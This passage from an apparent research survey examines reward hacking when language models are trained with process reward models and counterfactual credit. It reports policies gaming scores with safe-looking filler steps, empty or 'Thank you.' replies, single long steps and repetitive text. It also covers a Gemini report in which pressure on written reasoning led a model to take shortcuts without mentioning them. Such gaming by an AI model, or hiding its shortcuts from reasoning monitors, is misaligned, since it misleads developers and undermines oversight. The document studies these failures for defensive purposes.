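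Researchers know much more about policies that receive a proxy as their reward than about policies whose updates are weighted by one. A reward gives a stronger incentive to raise the score, because a high score always increases the reward, whereas the incentive from a weight can reverse when the policy is likely to fail. Experiments with proxy rewards show how a score can become unreliable under training, but not how quickly this would happen if the score were used as a weight.

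### Summed step scores and safe-looking filler

Of the 42 methods in Zhang's audit, 32 explicitly address tasks whose intermediate steps are hard to verify. One way to handle such tasks is to use a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. A step's credit is usually the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the response, so every step with a positive score raises the total, even if it contributes nothing to the solution.

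In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K, a set of human judgements about the steps of maths solutions, and used the PRM's scores as rewards. (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who studied cancellation in GRPO, are a different group.) In one of their examples, a nine-step response has three steps of thinking about the problem and six of solving it, with mistakes. The scores below follow from the credits reported in *Stop Summation*.

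| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
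| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The process reward model (PRM) scored the steps sensibly, but summing its scores made thinking steps more likely and solving steps less likely. The policy came to produce thinking steps without solving the problems. Runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

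Their method, PURE, judges a response by its worst step instead. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each score by a factor that is largest for the lowest scores:

adjusted score of step i = scoreᵢ · exp(−scoreᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−scoreⱼ/T)

The credit for a step is then the sum of the adjusted scores from that step onwards. As T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. The table uses T = 1, and the training runs used T = 0.1.

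### What taking the minimum leaves open

Suppose a correct solution has three steps with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Adding five filler steps that score 0.8 each would raise the sum from 2.1 to 6.1 but leave the minimum at 0.6, so a policy rewarded on the minimum gains nothing by padding. However, a response with only one harmless remark that scores 0.8 would have a higher minimum than the correct solution.

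The PURE runs eventually failed in much this way. With only the PRM as a reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 49.3%, against 48.3% with rewards for correct answers. But at step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. The policy had begun to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for such a reply can't take into account that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved checkpoint, so a good benchmark result doesn't rule out a later collapse.

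The choice of baseline produced a third kind of gaming. In one version, the researchers subtracted the average step score of the other responses once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each total 0.5, the one with ten steps scores −0.5 and the one with two steps scores +0.3. The policy learned to write its whole response as one very long step. A step-level importance score could have the same weakness if the policy decides where each step ends.

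Correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems did help when combined with the minimum. Training was about as stable as with correct-answer rewards on all the problems, and the average rose to 53.3%. The stability is better evidence than the average, because nine extra correct answers on AMC23's 40 questions account for 4.5 of the 5 points gained over correct-answer rewards alone. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run with another model, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the answer checker had marked long, highly repetitive responses correct for the first time.

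Early progress under a PRM is also weak evidence that its scores are good. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models don't. The PURE experiments started from three Qwen2.5 models, two of which were Qwen2.5-Math models.

### Newer step scorers

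*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a PRM trained on human step labels with one trained without them. Each served as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM started gaming its reward substantially later, stayed closer to its starting point, and wrote longer responses.

The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training procedure. To separate the effects of these, the researchers trained another PRM by the ordinary supervised procedure, but on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. The trivial form of gaming disappeared, which suggests that the human labels were the problem. They may contain patterns that a PRM can overfit, perhaps that harmless opening steps almost always have a positive label. The result doesn't show that the new labels would withstand longer training or subtler forms of gaming.

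Detecting gaming requires a second measurement that isn't part of the reward. For two released PRMs, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with the PRM score as the reward, and also tracks true accuracy. A widening gap between the two would indicate gaming. Accuracy is a coarse measure here because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

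*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests a fixed PRM on individual solutions instead. It alters a solution, verifies that its correctness has changed, and checks whether the total score goes up. If the change made a correct solution wrong, better reasoning can't explain a higher score. The paper also collects the failures in an indexed archive. Developers can use such an archive to check which known weaknesses a new scorer still has, but even if the scorer resists every archived attack, training could still find another weakness.

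### Training pressure on written reasoning

Gaming can also make a problem look smaller than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage, which covers a small run that was not part of any production model.

| Measurement | Change during training |
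|---|---|
| Frequency of words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that shortcuts had become more common, but someone who read only the reasoning would have thought they were becoming rarer. Suppose the policy took 1,000 shortcuts in a sample at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end, a fall of only 10%, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features of solutions and not to a count of shortcuts, but it shows how badly the word count could mislead.

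Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than ordinary training, caused the fall.

A developer who weights tokens by a judge's reading of the reasoning, or by the presence of certain words, could make the same mistake. If training puts pressure on the text, the text is no longer an independent measure of what the policy does. Features of the solutions were more informative here because they measured the behaviour directly.

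### Whether replayed effects resist gaming

A counterfactual score depends on how the runs end, so a policy can't raise it just by sounding careful. But the policy usually writes the continuations, and often the alternatives, so changing the policy also changes the measurement.

How much this matters depends on how the update uses the score. Suppose an agent can choose between two routes, and a researcher compares the agent's next action on each route with a reference action.

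| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Success after the agent's action | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Success after the reference action | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Measured effect | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Success plus measured effect | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If the effect replaces the advantage, as in Meng and colleagues' method, the earlier choice of route still depends only on success, and training favours A. If a developer adds the effect to the reward instead, training favours B. The agent would then learn to seek out fragile situations where the reference does badly, because its own actions look most valuable there.

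Meng and colleagues tried a version that counts the credit twice, once in the reward and once as the advantage. In their search tasks, success requires both the right answer and the complete supporting evidence. On the MuSiQue question set, this double counting lowered success from 36.8% to 35.9%, averaged over eight seeds. Letting the reference depend on the agent's action lowered it to 35.3%. Both drops are in the direction the theory suggests, but they are about as large as the variation between seeds, and neither shows that the agents were gaming the score.

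Replay also can't correct a bad grader. If the grader wrongly rewards an action, replaying it will correctly show that it raises the reward, and training will reinforce it more precisely. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the grader's labels, their method's success rate on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%, almost the same as the 30.1% for a comparison method. With clean labels, their method had led by 3.9 points.

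### The hacking rates in an earlier version

An early version of this work, *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, reported rates of reward hacking directly. By an automatic measure, the rate was 3.9% for the new method and 7.2% for a comparison method with the same information. Human auditors found somewhat higher rates, 4.6% and 8.1%. Under attacks designed to evade the detector, the new method's rate rose to 7.1%, almost the comparison method's rate without such attacks.

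The abstract and main results of the current version don't include a hacking rate. The method and most of the tasks have also changed. The early version estimated credit partly by deleting or replacing text and altering tool outputs, while the current one replays alternative actions. The early version's hacking rates are therefore not evidence about the current method.

The closest measure in the current version is the rate of unsupported claims, though these can also be honest mistakes. Three people independently checked answers to 600 prompts without knowing which method had produced each answer. By majority vote, they found unsupported claims in 46 answers from the new method, 55 from the comparison method that learns from replays, and 73 from a method without replays. The nine-answer difference between the first two is small, and the new method did slightly worse on the questions that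 required long answers.

Most of the improvement on this measure came from penalising such claims. On MuSiQue, Meng and colleagues switched the penalties and the replayed credit on and off separately:

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Replayed credit | 14.1% | 6.3% |

Replayed credit lowered the share of unsupported claims by about 3 percentage points, and the penalties by nearly 8. Because the penalties target unsupported claims directly, the human audit is a more independent test of whether the agents improved.

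### Frozen scorers

A policy can still learn to exploit a frozen scorer's weaknesses, even though it can't change the scorer. In the PURE experiments, the PRM was separate from the policy and stayed fixed during training, but the policy still learned to give empty replies, which the PRM rewarded. A frozen scorer is more useful for monitoring, because any change in its scores must come from the text.

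*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* recommends a scorer from a different model family than the policy. It argues that a policy can exploit its self-consistency more easily than the biases of a model with a different training history. This is plausible for scores such as entropy, which a policy can change just by becoming more confident. But two families can share a weakness, especially if their developers trained them on similar labels.

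For image generators, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GARDO, a method that adds a penalty where the reward model is very uncertain. The penalty is meant to stop policies from drifting into those regions and getting inflated scores there. GARDO also rewards variety within a batch and gradually updates the reference model that keeps the policy from straying too far. The uncertainty penalty can't help when the reward model is confident but wrong.

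### Recalibration during training

Cheng and colleagues call repeated retraining of the PRM alongside the policy essential, but they leave it to future work. Meng and colleagues provide the best available test of something similar. They train a predictor on earlier replays and use it to estimate the credit of every new action. They then replay a random subset of the actions and correct the estimates:

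credit = prediction + (replayed difference − prediction) / chance of replay

Actions that the researchers don't replay keep their predicted scores. Suppose the policy finds a kind of action that the predictor scores at +0.2 when its true effect is zero. If the researchers replay a quarter of these actions, the other three quarters keep +0.2, and the replayed ones get 0.2 + (0 − 0.2)/0.25 = −0.6 on average. The overall average is zero, so the policy gains nothing in expectation from exploiting the predictor's error. This only works if the researchers freeze the predictor before running the replays and record the correct chance of replay.

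The correction makes the updates noisier. With the default minimum chance of 5%, it can multiply a prediction error by 20. The largest 1% of contributions made up 26% of the total size of an update, and 4 of 32 restarts in a stress test became unstable.

The comparison method uses the same kind of predictor and has the same access to replays, but trains on the predictions without correcting them. It succeeded on 52.5% of questions in HotpotQA and 33.0% in MuSiQue, while the corrected version succeeded on 56.7% and 36.8%. Refitting a score to fresh measurements was therefore less effective than correcting it directly.

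It isn't clear that gaming explains the difference. When Meng and colleagues gave a corrected and an uncorrected update identical data from one checkpoint, the corrected one was ahead by only 0.12 and 0.36 points, and both intervals included zero, so the advantage must build up over many updates. Small errors could accumulate, or the policy could move towards actions whose credit the predictor overestimates. Plotting predicted credit against replayed credit during training would help distinguish these explanations.

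It is also uncertain how often to repeat the measurements. Meng and colleagues varied how many updates they made before replacing the policy that finishes the replays with the current policy.

| Updates between replacements | Average change in credit | Success on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 36.7% |
| 8 | 0.039 | 36.1% |

The credit became steadily more out of date, but success changed little relative to the variation between seeds, which was about one point. Credit for search actions moved more than twice as much as credit for final answers, probably because a search determines which evidence the agent can reach later. Eight updates is a short time in a run of hundreds, so the table doesn't support measuring credit only once, at the start.

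### Interventions kept out of training

A developer can also set aside some interventions only for testing. Meng and colleagues checked their credit estimates at 128 decision points, using 4,096 pairs of replays at each. The correlations were 0.94 for HotpotQA and 0.96 for MuSiQue. However, these estimates were averages over 256 repetitions of the replay procedure, while a training update uses only one, so the check shows that the procedure is accurate on average but does not establish that the credit in any single update is accurate.

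The researchers also edited the evidence behind some questions and kept these edits out of training. In one example, the agent had to name the city where a museum's founder was born. Once the passage about the birthplace was removed, the agent should have answered that the evidence no longer established the city. The comparison agent still gave the old answer, while the agent trained with corrected credit recognised that the birthplace was missing.

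The test used four kinds of edit that change the meaning of the evidence, with 300 pairs of questions for each kind. Agents trained with the corrected method responded properly 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for agents trained with the comparison method. This is good evidence that the earlier gain reflects better use of evidence, because the agents couldn't have learned to exploit these edits. Agents trained with C3, which also uses executed replays, averaged about 67.5%, so most of the advantage isn't specific to the new correction.

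Such a test loses its value if developers train on it. In the PURE run that collapsed at step 365, an automatic measure of repetition clearly detected the problem. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving zero reward to the responses it flagged, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed.
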